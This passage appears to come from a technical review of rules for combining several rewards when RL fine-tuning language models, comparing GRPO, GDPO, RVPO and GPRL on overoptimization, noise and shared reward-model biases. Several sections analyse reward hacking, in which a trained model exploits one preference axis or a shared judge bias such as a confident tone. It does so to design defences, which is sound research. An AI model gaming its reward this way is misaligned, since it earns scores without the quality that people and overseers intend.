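| Weighted sum (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
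| Mean of standardized rewards (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| RVPO | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| One overall score (GRPO) | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

Quality fell after the best checkpoint under every rule. The rules differed much more in the size of this decline than in peak quality, so RVPO helped mainly by slowing the decline. In the last row, the judge gave each response a single overall score instead of checking the criteria separately. With the two larger models, quality fell less when training used this score than when it used the weighted sum of criteria. This shows that splitting a judgment into many components can make the late decline worse. It doesn't show that summing accelerates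 overoptimization, because the overall score is not one of the criteria in the sum.

The schedule for k affects the final score. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for that model without a separate development set, then used it unchanged for the other two sizes. The comparison is therefore fairer at those two sizes.

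With only two rewards, one for correct tool calls and one for correct format, RVPO learned the format sooner than GDPO, but the two methods reached about the same final accuracy (71.9% for both with the smaller model).

Giving more weight to low scores also gives more weight to noise. When Montero and colleagues made one criterion's verdicts random, its share of the weight rose from 0.92 to 2.1 times the equal share it has under GDPO when they used the minimum, and from 1.01 to 1.19 times when they used RVPO. Neither rule distinguishes an unreliable criterion from a difficult one. The test was mild because the noise was independent for each response, so the model had nothing to exploit.

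Standardization also changes which reward is treated as the lowest. In the earlier example, the only response of 16 to fail an easy check got a standardized score of −3.87. If only one of 16 meets a hard criterion, the others get −0.26. For a response that fails both, RVPO at k = 1 puts 97% of the weight on the easy criterion, counting only these two. RVPO is therefore better at keeping a model from breaking requirements it usually meets than at helping it learn difficult ones.

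### A preference model with several axes

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that compares two responses along several learned axes. Unlike a single score, it can represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method, GPRL, measures how well each response does against the rest of its group on each axis, standardizes the results for each axis and adds them with weights λ that depend on the prompt.

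Umer and colleagues give a condition for rejecting a response that exploits one axis at the expense of the others. Compared with a balanced response, the exploiting one must lose more than it gains:

sum over the other axes of λ · loss > λ · gain on the exploited axis.

With three equally weighted axes, a gain of 2 on one axis outweighs losses of 0.8 on each of the others, but not losses of 1.2. The same condition applies to GPRL as to any weighted sum, because its marginal weights don't depend on a response's scores. Standardization helps by limiting the possible gain, since no response in a group of eight can be more than 2.65 standard deviations above average on any axis.

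GPRL's other defense changes the weights over time. It tracks each axis's share of the variance among responses and measures drift as the KL divergence of the current shares from the initial ones. If three equal shares become 70%, 15% and 15%, the drift is 0.28. When the drift exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weight of the axis whose share has grown, raises the other weights and strengthens the KL penalty. In this example, the controller at its strongest setting would multiply the three weights by 0.29, 1.36 and 1.36.

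Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, GPRL reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests. GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on the same data, reached 41.9%. With one axis instead of three, GPRL reached 44.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra axes. These may have made the preference model more accurate, a benefit separate from the combination rule.

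Standardizing all the axes together instead of separately lowered the win rate to 52.3% and lengthened the average response from 1,600 tokens to 2,104. Turning off the controller lowered the win rate by 3.7 points after three epochs and by 8.7 after five. It is unclear how the controller produced the gain at three epochs. Without it, drift at the end of the third epoch was 0.11, below the threshold at which the controller acts, although drift may have been higher earlier.

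### Errors shared by every reward

Umer and colleagues acknowledge that GPRL can't protect a quality that its preference model doesn't represent, and that it amplifies any bias the model has. Other rules have the same limitation. Suppose two rewards both overrate a confident tone by 2 points. A mediocre but confident response that deserves (0, 0) then scores (2, 2), the same as the balanced response in the earlier example. With references of 0, the error raises the sum by 4, the minimum by 2 and the log-sigmoid sum by 1.13.

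Saturation does limit the damage from larger shared errors. From (0, 0), the log-sigmoid sum can rise by at most 1.39, while the plain sum and the minimum can rise without limit. At τ = 1, a shared error can therefore multiply a response's odds relative to a response correctly scored at (0, 0) by at most 4. At τ = 0.1, the limit is about a million, so saturation gives little protection when the KL penalty is weak.
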